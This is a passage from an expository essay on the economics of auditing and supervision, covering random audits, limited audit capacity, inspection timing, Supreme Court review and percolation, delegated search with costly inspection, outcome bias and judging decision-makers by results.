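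The refund is the oddest feature. A division that truthfully reports 2 hands over everything and gets it all back if head office audits it. The large upfront payment makes "2" a less attractive lie for a division with 3, while the refund lowers what an honest division expects to pay. Honest divisions therefore never mind an audit, and some would prefer one. Border and Sobel note that this also holds when subordinates dislike risk, a case Mookherjee and Png studied, but could not establish whether audit rates still fall steadily as reported wealth rises.

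Refunds make it even harder for head office to commit to its audit rule, because it has to pay for an audit whose finding it already knows and then return the money. Border and Sobel borrow an example from Kurosawa in which brigands demand tribute from a village. The villagers may well doubt that the brigands will search the village and then leave with nothing. To be believed, Border and Sobel suggest, the brigands could swear by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy. If the supervisor can't be trusted to do anything but take everything after an audit, random audits lose their advantage, and head office is back to 1.00 in the earlier example.

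### Choosing among rival candidates

Random audits are not always best, even when the supervisor can fully commit to an audit rule. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies problems like that of a dean who has one job slot to give to one of several departments. Every department wants the slot, and only the department itself knows how much the dean would gain by giving it the slot. The dean can't charge for the slot but can check a department's claim at a cost.

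Under the best rule, the dean names a favoured department and a threshold in advance. If no other department's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is above the threshold, the dean gives the favourite the slot without checking anyone. Otherwise the dean checks the department with the highest claimed value net of that cost, which may be the favourite, and gives it the slot if the claim is true.

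Suppose there are two departments, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. Choosing the favourite without a check gives the dean 0.5 on average. If the other department claims t, checking the higher of the two claims gives the dean (1 + t²)/2 − 0.08 on average, which exceeds 0.5 only when t is above 0.4, so the dean should check only then. This rule gives the dean 0.61 on average, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.50 for never checking.

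Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is either of this kind or a lottery among equally good rules of this kind. The deterrence formula helps explain why the dean can't save money by checking only some of the winning claims. A weak department that isn't the favourite gets nothing if it is honest, so it has nothing to lose by lying. F is therefore zero, and the audit rate needed to deter the department is 100%.

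A department is a better favourite if it is harder to check, if its value tends to be higher, or if its value is less variable. The theorem requires that the departments' values are independent and that a check always reveals the truth. It also requires that the dean can commit to the checking rule, because a dean who expects honest claims would rather hand over the slot without checking.

The best rule again involves chance when the supervisor has less power. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), the supervisor checks the winner after awarding the prize and can impose only a limited penalty for lying. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everybody above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. Weak candidates gain less by lying because they have some chance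 of winning when they are honest. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), a supervisor divides a sum among several claimants and can audit only a fixed number of them. The best rule combines random audits of selected claimants with deliberate departures from the ideal division.

### Too few audits to go round

When an agency has a fixed number of audits, honesty and mass fraud can both be stable. This problem doesn't arise when it pays a price per audit instead. In Das and colleagues' example with payments of 1 and 2, suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency can do only 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the agency can audit 40% of them, well above the 25% needed to deter lying. But if all 1,000 claim it, the agency can audit only 20%, and applicants gain by lying.

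Das and colleagues assume that subordinates will settle on whichever stable pattern of behavior is worst for the supervisor. They prove that with 250 audits or fewer, no rule can exclude the pattern in which everyone claims the higher payment. The agency therefore needs enough capacity to deter people when everyone else is cheating, although it would use only about half of that capacity if applicants were honest.

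An agency with an audit budget has to adjust its audit rate to the number of claims. Das and colleagues prove that an agency that pays per audit does no better by announcing in advance how its rates will depend on the claims it receives than by using fixed rates. They assume that the population is so large that no single applicant affects the totals, and that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments.

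If the budget is too small to deter everybody, concentrating it can work better than spreading it evenly. Suppose ten branches each make 100 decisions in which the officer is tempted to cheat, officers are deterred only if the chance of an audit is at least 20%, and head office can afford 100 audits. If it spreads them evenly, each decision has a 10% chance of being audited and every officer cheats. The audits correct 100 decisions and leave 900 bad ones. If head office instead announces that it will audit 25% of these decisions at four branches, the officers there don't cheat, and the other six branches make 600 bad decisions.

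Head office has to name the four branches, because if it kept them secret, officers everywhere would again see a 10% risk. Officers in the other six will then know they are safe, but that does no harm here because a 10% risk wasn't deterring them anyway. Head office still shouldn't say which files it will read.

Such crackdowns are a mistake when a low audit rate already deters many people. If half the officers at every branch would stop cheating at an audit rate of 5% and the rest only at 40%, spreading the audits prevents 500 bad decisions, while auditing 40% of 250 decisions prevents only 250. Concentrating audits works better than spreading them when each increase in the audit rate deters more people than the last, but worse when the first few audits provide most of the deterrence. The economists Edward Lazear, in 2006, and Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, in 2010, developed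 the theory of this choice.

A crackdown also needs strong commitment, because head office must keep reading files from honest officers at four branches even though it knows that officers at the other six are cheating.

### Inspections over time

The argument about announcing a rate but not the files also applies to dates. If an inspection shows only that day's conditions, such as the cash in a till, a published timetable protects the supervisor only on those days. If the inspector can read old files, a timetable works better, because today's cheating will still be visible at the next visit.

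Even then, random inspection dates can deter more than fixed ones. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance each month of moving to a job where they can't be penalized. If head office inspects every December, an officer who cheats just after an inspection has only a 28% chance of still being there for the next. If it instead inspects each month with probability 1/12, it makes the same number of visits on average, but the chance of an inspection before the officer leaves is 43%, whichever month the officer cheats. The penalty needed to deter cheating at any time falls from 3.5 times the gain to 2.3 times.

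Just before December, by contrast, a timetable deters far more than it needs to. But random dates sometimes put two inspections close together, and the second may reveal little new. A supervisor who wants up-to-date information as well as good behaviour therefore has reason to space some inspections regularly. Lukyanov cites Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) on the best inspection policy when both aims matter.

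The chance of an audit need not stay constant if the reason for suspicion grows over time. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, taxpayers start with low incomes and switch permanently to high incomes at a random time, which they can hide. The best audit policy runs in cycles, in which the authority leaves a taxpayer alone at first and begins random audits only after the taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough.

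The audit rate should also rise when subordinates have less to lose. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to whoever claims to value it most. The planner can audit a winner afterwards but can't take the resource back. The only penalty is to exclude a liar from all later rounds, which is a weaker threat when fewer rounds remain.

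Their rule therefore makes the chance of an audit inversely proportional to the number of rounds left and to how often the winner usually wins. Suppose three departments win equally often and at least one of them always values the resource at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit rate is then 2.4% with 10,000 rounds left and 100% for the last 240. That adds up to about 1,100 audits, plus some at the start, and a million rounds would need only about twice as many. Dai and colleagues prove that the total value lost through bad allocations is then at most 9. With a fixed audit rate, their guarantee is that strong only if the planner audits two-thirds of all rounds.

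The planner has to estimate how often each department should win, using reports that the departments may distort. The rule therefore lets every department flag a biased estimate, and is designed so that doing so is in the department's own interest. Dai and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for at least one stable pattern of behaviour, but they don't show that it holds for all of them, as their guarantee for the fixed rate does.

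### When subordinates doubt the supervisor's capacity

An announced audit rate deters only subordinates who believe the supervisor can audit that often. In Lukyanov's model, a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can work properly or has a lasting limitation, such as a lack of staff. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, and each period without one makes it think a limitation is more likely.

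In Lukyanov's numerical example, the inspector is equally likely at first to be limited or capable. A limited inspector audits 2% of the time and a capable one who tries hard audits 80% of the time, so the firm expects a 41% chance of an audit, well above the 22% needed to deter it in a single period. If the firm assumes that a capable inspector would have tried hard, one period without an audit raises the probability that the inspector is limited from 50% to 83%, and the expected chance of an audit falls to 15%. The firm then has a reason to cheat even if its inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

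Firms that care about the future may take longer to fall into the trap, since detection ends the relationship in this model. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium. The trap is guaranteed after 61 missed audits when the firm gives next period half the weight of this one, and after 575 when the weight is 90%, but it could begin much sooner.

A clean audit has the opposite effect. At the start of the example, it would raise the expected audit rate from 41% to 78%. A supervisor who publishes only violations hides this evidence from other subordinates, so it makes sense to publish clean audits too.

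Steadier capacity also helps. Suppose the limited inspector audits 12% of the time and the capable one 70%, which leaves the average at 41%. After one missed audit, the firm still expects an audit rate of 27%, above the 22% threshold. The expected rate falls below the threshold only after a second missed audit.

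## When should the supervisor look, and how closely?

An audit rate sets how many files a supervisor reads. For each question, the supervisor also has to choose when to step in, how much to read and what to check first. Waiting can be worthwhile because other subordinates may soon face the same question, and the supervisor can learn from their decisions without an audit.

### Waiting for more decisions

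Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts* (2013), model this choice for the US Supreme Court. Lower courts face a new legal question one after another, and each adopts rule A or rule B. After each decision, the Supreme Court either settles the question for all courts or waits for another lower court to decide it, which lawyers call percolation. In this model, the Supreme Court learns only from the lower courts' decisions and never reads a case file.

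Let v be the probability that A is the right rule, given the decisions so far. A lower court wrongly adopts A with probability λ_A when B is right, and wrongly adopts B with probability λ_B when A is right. By Bayes' rule, another decision for A moves v to

v_A = v(1 − λ_B) / [v(1 − λ_B) + (1 − v)λ_A]

and a decision for B moves it to

v_B = vλ_B / [vλ_B + (1 − v)(1 − λ_A)]

Imposing the wrong rule causes a loss of L. Each round of waiting costs k because the question stays open, and a further c if the lower courts already disagree. Let I be 1 if they disagree and 0 if they don't, let P_A and P_B be the chances that the next court adopts A or B, and let W be the lowest expected loss from a given point on. The Supreme Court should stop waiting when

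min(v, 1 − v) × L ≤ k + Ic + P_A W(v_A) + P_B W(v_B)

The left side is the expected loss from imposing the likelier rule now. The right side is the cost of one more round plus the expected loss after it. The solution is to impose A if v is above an upper threshold, impose B if it is below a lower one, and wait in between.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the two rules start out equally likely, every lower court is right 80% of the time, k is 0.02L and c is 0.08L. After one decision for A, the expected loss is 0.2L from ruling at once and 0.156L from waiting, so the Court waits. If the next court also adopts A, the Court is 94% sure of A and rules. If the next court adopts B, the Court is back at 50%. Waiting for a third decision then adds a loss of 0.1L but cuts the expected loss from error from 0.5L to 0.2L, so the Court waits again and follows the third court. The best policy here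 is therefore to choose the first rule that two courts have adopted.

The value of waiting depends on how accurate the lower courts are. With the same costs, the Supreme Court would rule after a single decision if lower courts were right 98% of the time, because it would have little left to learn. It would also do so if they were right 60% of the time, because it would learn too little from each further decision. Clark and Kastellec find the same pattern in simulations with up to ten lower-court decisions. In their simulations, the Court also waits longer when a wrong rule does more harm and rules sooner when conflict does more harm.

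Their most distinctive result is that whether the Supreme Court should wait to resolve a conflict depends on when the conflict starts. In the example, if the first court adopts A and the second adopts B, the Supreme Court has no idea which rule is right, so it waits. If the first three courts adopt A and the fourth adopts B, the Supreme Court is still 94% sure of A, and it should end the conflict immediately because one more decision couldn't change its mind.

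A lower court's bias changes how much each of its decisions reveals. Suppose a court that leans towards A adopts it 95% of the time when A is right and 50% of the time when B is right. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, a decision for A makes A only 66% likely to be right, while a decision for B makes B 91% likely to be right. The Supreme Court can therefore stop waiting sooner after decisions that go against a lower court's leaning. There is no point in waiting for a court that would decide the same way whichever answer was right. If the Supreme Court itself would rather err towards A, it needs less evidence to impose A, so it rules sooner when a B breaks a run of As than when an A breaks a run of Bs.

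All of this assumes that lower courts decide independently, and waiting is worth less if they copy one another.

### Does the Supreme Court wait?

Clark and Kastellec tested the prediction about late conflicts with Lindquist and Klein's data on conflicts the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. The data cover 336 legal questions and 1,500 appeals court decisions. In 46% of the conflicts created by the second decision on a question, the Court stepped in before another appeals court ruled. The share rose to 71% for conflicts created by the seventh decision.

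The direction is right, but I don't think the comparison is much evidence of learning. Few conflicts start that late, so the 71% comes from a small number of cases. There are also only 13 federal appeals courts, so once seven have ruled, few are left to rule before the Supreme Court does. And a question that has reached seven appeals courts probably comes up often, which makes disagreement more harmful and gives the Court another reason to hurry.

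The data are better evidence that the Court tolerates conflict. It let at least one more appeals court decide in 53% of the conflicts, all of which it eventually thought worth resolving. This is consistent with the Court learning, but a full calendar or a wait for a suitable case would also cause delays.

### A second decision or the first file?

In Clark and Kastellec's model, the Court can't review a case without settling the question it raises. Many other supervisors can choose between auditing the first decision and having a second subordinate decide the same case from scratch. An audit shows the supervisor evidence that already influenced the first decision, while a second subordinate may draw on new evidence but reports only a conclusion.

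This comparison, which is not from the literature, uses the loan officer who approves only applicants who pass two tests, each right 80% of the time. The officer has just refused an applicant, so the probability that the applicant is good is 0.27. A second officer could apply the same rule using two new tests. An approval from the second officer would raise the probability to 0.86, and another refusal would lower it to 0.12. A wrongful approval carries a loss of 1.

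| Loss from a wrongful refusal | Value of reading the first file | Value of a second decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In the first row, no finding in the file would change the supervisor's choice, but an approval from the second officer would, and the second officer approves 20% of the time. In the next row, the second officer's decision is also worth more than the audit.

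In the last row, the supervisor would overturn every refusal without more information, so she needs to know which refusals can safely stand. If a file has two fails, the chance that the applicant is good is only 6%, half what it is after a second refusal. This makes the audit more valuable than a second decision once the loss from a wrongful refusal reaches about 3.1.

These values leave out the effort of reading the file and the delay and work of a second decision. If reading the file takes an hour and the second officer's decision takes a month, the audit may be the better choice in the middle row too.

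### Reversing without reading

A supervisor can also overturn a decision without looking at the evidence. The Supreme Court comes close to this with summary reversal, in which it overturns a lower court without full written arguments or a hearing. *Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) compares this quick review with a full one. In their model, a full review takes effort and reveals the facts. A quick review does neither, so it isn't an audit.

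The cases are again searches, with intrusiveness x spread evenly from 0 to 1. The higher court's loss from a wrong decision is the distance between x and its cut-point H. With probability p, the lower court is aligned, meaning it has the same cut-point. Otherwise it is misaligned and wants to exclude evidence from milder searches too. The higher court doesn't know which kind of lower court it faces, and the lower court doesn't know how much effort a full review would take.

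Suppose an aligned court in practice excludes when x is at least x_A, and a misaligned one when x is at least x_M. Hirsch and colleagues show that the higher court does better to reverse an unread exclusion than to let it stand if

p(x_A − H)² + (1 − p)(H − x_M)² > (1 − H)²

The right side measures how much good exclusions would do if every lower court followed the higher court's wishes, and the left side measures how far the two kinds of court depart from those wishes.

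Quick review makes a misaligned court comply more. If that court excluded evidence whenever it liked, the higher court would suspect every exclusion and reverse them all without reading them. For its exclusions to have any chance of surviving, the misaligned court has to admit the evidence from some of the mildest searches.

But a higher court that reviews quickly can also reverse a correct decision. An aligned lower court may know that a search was intrusive enough to justify exclusion, but also that an exclusion looks suspicious. The higher court never reverses an admission without reading the file, so when the case is close and reversal is embarrassing enough, the lower court admits evidence that both courts would want to exclude. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering. It undermines the Nixon principle because an admission may now be a mistake, so the higher court has to read some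 of those files as well.

### When quick review hurts the supervisor

A supervisor can be worse off for having an extra option, even if it requires no resources and nobody forces them to use it. An extreme example, again with invented numbers, shows how. In it, H is 0.6 and half the lower courts are aligned. The misaligned courts want exclusion in every case, so strongly that full review alone doesn't deter them. Reversal hurts an aligned court more than any wrong decision does.

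Without quick review, aligned courts make no mistakes and misaligned ones always exclude. The higher court loses 0.09 per case from these mistakes. If the effort of a full review is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, reviews recover 0.029 of that 0.09, net of effort.

With quick review, misaligned courts admit the evidence when x is below 0.2, and aligned courts always admit it. The loss from mistakes falls slightly, to 0.08. But reviews recover only 0.017, because smaller mistakes, spread over both kinds of decision, have replaced the worst ones.

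| Effort of a full review | Expected loss, full review only | Expected loss, quick review also available |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.084 | 0.077 |

Hirsch and colleagues prove more generally that when the higher court uses quick review, lower-court decisions are better on average, and any harm comes from full review becoming less valuable. Quick review helps if full review takes enough effort. It hurts if the higher court is fairly moderate and the misaligned lower court is extreme enough.

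The higher court would sometimes gain by promising to use quick review less, but it has trouble keeping such a promise because once an exclusion arrives, the lower court clearly hasn't pandered in that case, and restraint no longer seems to achieve anything. Making reversal more embarrassing for judges isn't a reliable remedy either. It makes misaligned courts comply more readily, which reduces the need for quick review, but also gives aligned courts more reason to pander.

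A norm can help when a promise can't. Golde (2025) reports in *The Decline of Summary Reversals at the U.S. Supreme Court* that, by custom, a summary reversal usually needs the votes of six of the nine justices instead of five. Golde counts about seven summary reversals a year in the Court's 2005 to 2020 Terms and about one a year in the next four. In the first decade of that period, 45 of the 73 summary reversals overturned decisions that had favoured prisoners or denied immunity to police and prison officers. The model predicts this pattern for a conservative Court that distrusts liberal decisions.

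The decline is harder to match to the model. Golde suggests that lower courts have become more conservative, which fits, because a smaller gap between the courts reduces quick review in the model. Golde also suggests that emergency applications have left the justices short of time, but in the model a busier higher court uses quick review more, because it takes no effort. Real summary reversals do take effort, since somebody has to read the petition and write an opinion.

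### What to check first

So far the subordinate has chosen between two or three possible decisions. When there are a hundred sites to choose from, the supervisor can inspect the one the subordinate recommends, inspect others, accept one without inspecting it, or not consult the subordinate at all. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies which of these the supervisor should do.

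The economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem for a supervisor who searches alone and must inspect an option before taking it. Each option has an index σ, set so that the expected amount by which the option's value exceeds σ equals the cost of inspecting it. The supervisor inspects options from the highest index down and stops when the best value found beats every remaining index.

Suppose one option is worth 10 or 0 with equal chances, another is worth 20 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing, and inspecting either costs 1. Their indices are 8 and 10, so the supervisor should inspect the second option first because its index is higher, even though it is worth less on average. This plan yields 4.6 on average after inspection costs. If the supervisor may also take an option without inspecting it, it is better to inspect the second option and, if it is worth nothing, take the first uninspected,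 which yields 5.5. Allowing uninspected choices makes the general problem much harder. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

A subordinate who knows what every option is worth can help the supervisor even if the subordinate has other preferences and may lie. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, and inspecting one costs 0.02. A supervisor working alone does best by taking a site without inspecting it, which has an expected value of 0.01. If the supervisor instead asks for one proposal, inspects it and accepts it only if it is worth 1, a subordinate who gains nothing from a rejected proposal will name a good site whenever there is one. The supervisor's expected value is then 0.62.

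Inspecting the proposal isn't always worthwhile, though. If each site is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and an inspection costs 1, a supervisor who inspects can at best break even, while one who accepts a site unseen gains 0.5 on average.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that choosing between two simple plans gives the supervisor a guarantee. The first plan is to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it, which gives that expected value, A. The second is to ask for one proposal, inspect it, and accept it if its value minus the inspection cost meets a fixed threshold. This gives at least B/2 in expectation, where B is the expected value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost, counted as zero if no option is worth inspecting.

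The B/2 comes from setting the bar at B/2. Let q be the chance that at least one option clears it.

1. With probability q the supervisor gets at least B/2, even if the subordinate proposes the worst option that clears the bar.
2. For any given option, there is at least a 1 − q chance that no other option clears the bar. If that option does, the subordinate has to propose it, and the supervisor gets everything it is worth above the bar.
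3. Those amounts above the bar have a total expected value of at least B/2, so the supervisor gets at least qB/2 + (1 − q)B/2, which is B/2.

If consulting the subordinate is free, the better of the two plans brings in at least a third of what the best possible rule would. The best rule here is the one that does best against the least helpful subordinate, among rules the supervisor sets without knowing the subordinate's preferences. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee more than A + B. If F is the larger of A and B/2, then A + B is at most 3F, because A is at most F and B is at most 2F. When every option costs the same to inspect, the guarantee rises from a third to a half.

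They also give an example in which the supervisor gets barely more than a third of what the best plan would bring. Two options each have a 1% chance of being worth 100 and are free to inspect, and a third is certainly worth 1. The best plan is to inspect the two long shots and fall back on the third, which brings in 2.97 on average. Since A is 1 and B/2 is just under 1, the supervisor takes an option unseen and gets 1, but asking for a proposal would have brought in 1.99. A supervisor who can work out what each plan would bring should compare those figures instead of the guarantees.

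Inspecting options that the subordinate didn't propose can reveal something about the one they did, though neither simple plan includes such inspections. Suppose ten options each have a 5% chance of being worth 1 and are otherwise worthless. The supervisor lets the subordinate name one, inspects the other nine, and accepts the named option unseen only if all nine are worthless. A subordinate who knows of exactly one good option will then name it. This plan yields an average of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for a blind choice, but only if nine inspections take almost no effort.

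The guarantee shrinks if consulting the subordinate is costly, falling from a third to a quarter of the best possible result when the cost is a quarter of B. If consulting costs enough, a supervisor who searches alone with a near-optimal plan can get about half of the best possible result. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave the range in between as an open problem.

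## Can results take the place of auditing the evidence?

A supervisor who has no time to read files can wait and see how the decisions turn out. A lender's head office, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Even when results come too late for the case at hand, they can show which subordinates to trust with the next one.

### Good decisions with bad results

In the two-test example, 94% of the applicants the officer approved were sound, so about one in seventeen approved loans went bad even though the officer had read the evidence correctly.

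A bad result can still count against the officer if the supervisor hasn't read the file. Suppose head office thinks the officer is equally likely to be careful and approve only double passes, or careless and approve everybody. Half of a careless officer's loans go bad, compared with 1 in 17 of a careful officer's, so a default is 8.5 times as likely with a careless officer. A single default raises the probability that the officer is careless from 50% to 89%.

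Head office then opens the file and finds two passes. A careful officer approves only loans with two passes, while 34% of a careless officer's approvals have them. A loan with two passes is equally likely to default whoever approved it, so the default no longer counts against the officer. The probability that the officer is careless falls to 25%, lower than it was before the default.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) describe two situations in which results are a fair guide to the quality of a decision. One is when the decision-maker knew something the evaluator doesn't. The other is a run of similar decisions, from which people can learn the actual odds. If the evaluator already knows everything the decision-maker knew, the result of a single decision is irrelevant to its quality.

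### How many results it takes

Suppose a good officer's decisions turn out well 80% of the time and a poor officer's 70% of the time, and the supervisor starts with even odds on which kind of officer this is. Each good result multiplies the odds that the officer is good by 0.8/0.7, and each bad one multiplies them by 0.2/0.3. In logarithms, a good result adds 0.134 and a bad one subtracts 0.405, so one bad result cancels about three good ones. If the officer is in fact good, the average gain per result is

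0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257

Odds of 20 to 1, or 95% confidence, correspond to a log odds of ln 20, or about 2.996. Dividing this by the average gain per result gives about 116 results.

Even after 116 results, nearly half of good officers would be short of 20 to 1, and about one in nine would, by chance, have a record that looked more like a poor officer's.

| Good officer's success rate | Poor officer's success rate | Results needed on average |
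|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 33 |
| 80% | 70% | 116 |
| 80% | 75% | 428 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 9,700 |

Halving the gap between the officers roughly quadruples the number of decisions the supervisor needs to tell them apart. In the last row, the poor officer causes twice as many disasters as the good one, but disasters are so rare that the supervisor needs thousands of decisions to notice the difference.

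Now suppose an audit reveals directly whether the officer weighed the evidence properly. Say that good officers do so in 80% of cases and poor ones in 40%, and that a decision turns out well 85% of the time if the officer weighed the evidence properly and 60% of the time otherwise. These numbers produce the same success rates as before, 80% and 70%. The average gain per audit is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335

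The supervisor needs about nine audits, so one audit tells the supervisor as much about the officer as 13 results. Once the supervisor has audited a case, its result adds nothing about the officer, because anything else that affects the result is luck. In Blackwell's terms, the result is a garbling of the audit's findings.

This advantage depends on how well the auditor recognises good reasoning. If the auditor's verdict on each file is right only 70% of the time, the supervisor needs about 58 audits and learns only as much from each as from two results. Results usually take no effort to collect, so a supervisor with a mediocre auditor and a busy officer might reasonably wait for them.

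### When a contract should use more than results

A supervisor can pay officers for good results instead of using results to find good officers. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when further information would improve such a contract. In the model, a subordinate privately chooses how much effort to make, and effort and luck determine the payoff. Paying more for a better payoff encourages effort but also makes the subordinate's income depend on luck. A subordinate who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

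Write x for the payoff, a for the effort and y for some further signal that both sides can see, such as an audit finding. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together, given a. Holmström proves that both sides can gain from a contract that uses y unless

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

A supervisor who already knows the payoff x learns more about the subordinate's effort from y if and only if this equation fails. The informativeness principle is the rule that a contract should use every signal that adds information in this way.

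Even a very noisy signal is worth using to set pay if it takes no resources to collect. Tying pay to the signal adds risk, but people are nearly indifferent to very small risks, so if the adjustment to pay is small enough, the benefit of better incentives outweighs the added risk.

A supervisor can also use information that doesn't come from watching the subordinate. Suppose a careful officer's loans default 4% of the time in a normal year and a careless officer's 12%, while in a recession the rates are 25% and 30%. A default is three times as likely with a careless officer in a normal year, but only 1.2 times as likely in a recession. The state of the economy is not itself evidence about the officer, but it changes how much a supervisor can learn from a default, so the contract should penalise defaults less in a recession. Holmström's example is a repairman who should earn more if the part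 that broke was outside his control. Real contracts often leave out such information. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often don't depend on how other firms in the industry performed.

Holmström also shows that auditing remains informative if the supervisor does it only after a bad enough result, or only at random. But the principle doesn't give the size of the gain, so it can't show whether an audit is worth the effort.

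The result assumes that the supervisor keeps to the contract and that the subordinate dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a subordinate who is indifferent to risk, because such a person can bear the consequences of their own decisions. For example, a loan officer who owned the whole loan book would need no auditor, but few officers could afford to buy the book. Harris and Raviv also found no gain when the payoff shows exactly what the subordinate did.

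A more technical assumption is that the only temptation that matters is to do slightly less than the contract calls for. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows that a signal can be worthless when this assumption fails. For example, a record of hours in the office shows whether an employee is shirking, but it is no use if the real temptation is to come in every day and spend the firm's money on a pet project. A targeted audit of what the employee invested in would help in both cases. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a signal that helps detect every possible kind of misconduct almost always has value, with exceptions only when the numbers happen to balance exactly.

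The penalties in Holmström's model are meant to deter, like an audit rule fixed in advance. The supervisor can already work out that the subordinate did what was asked, so a bad result should lower the subordinate's pay but not the supervisor's opinion of them.

### People give results too much weight

People find it hard to separate a decision from its result. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3, clearly correct. In one case, a physician chose to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70.

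Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should have influenced their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven had rated decisions higher when the results were good.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey had 40 other students rate choices about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, he was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

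These students saw both versions of each case, which might have led them to think that results mattered. In a final experiment, 111 students each read only one version of a story about another student who chose decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other was a mystery. In two of the four versions, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card suggests the mystery deck is a good one. Yet the subjects put more trust in the person whose decision had been worse. After reading that the other student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let that student choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

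Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read one version. On the original scale, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication and classes it as successful.

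Unlike in the original study, most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that results should count, and only 44 said they should not. For most participants, then, the effect reflects a standard they accept, even though it is a poor one when the evaluator knows all the odds. The 44 who rejected the standard still rated the decision higher on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Since nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

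Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a sensible habit of judging decisions by their results. Outside the laboratory, evaluators rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is often evidence of a bad decision. A supervisor who has the file no longer needs to rely on the result in this way. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias. A simpler precaution is for the auditor to grade the file before learning how the case turned out.

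### Results that nobody sees

The examples so far have all been decisions with visible results. But nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused bail would have fled, or whether an applicant who was refused a bank loan would have repaid it.

Judging subordinates by results can make the wrong one look better. In the two-test example, head office wanted mixed records approved when a wrongful refusal cost twice as much as a wrongful approval. For an officer who approves mixed records, 73% of loans turn out well, compared with 94% for a cautious officer who insists on two passes. But the cautious officer's errors cost more, at 0.38 per case against 0.22, so head office would promote the wrong officer if it went by repayment rates. Reading a few of the cautious officer's refused files would reveal the problem, because about half of them would contain a mixed record.

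If cases are assigned at random, the supervisor can recover some of the missing information by comparing subordinates. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear in court. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 10 fail to appear. Nobody knows whether the 20 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have appeared, but the results for the 80 released are known. A researcher can rank those 80 by predicted risk and work out what would have happened if the lenient judge had also jailed the riskiest 20. If those 20 included 6 of the 10 who failed to appear, the remaining 60 releases would have led to 4 failures, compared with the strict judge's 6. The strict judge could therefore have released the same number of defendants with fewer failures to appear by choosing differently whom to jail.

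*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of comparison to study bail decisions in New York City. According to a summary of one finding in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021), the extra crime that came with more lenient judges was about what one would expect if those judges had picked their extra releases at random. If judges were good at ranking defendants by risk, the extra releases should have been safer than random picks.

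With this comparison, a researcher can detect that judges rank defendants poorly by risk without reading what the judges read, but can't tell why. A judge might have misjudged the risk, or might have given weight to something else, such as a defendant's job or children. The researcher can also test only the effect of jailing more of the lenient judge's defendants, not fewer, because there are no results for the people whom even that judge jailed.

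### Skill and caution among radiologists

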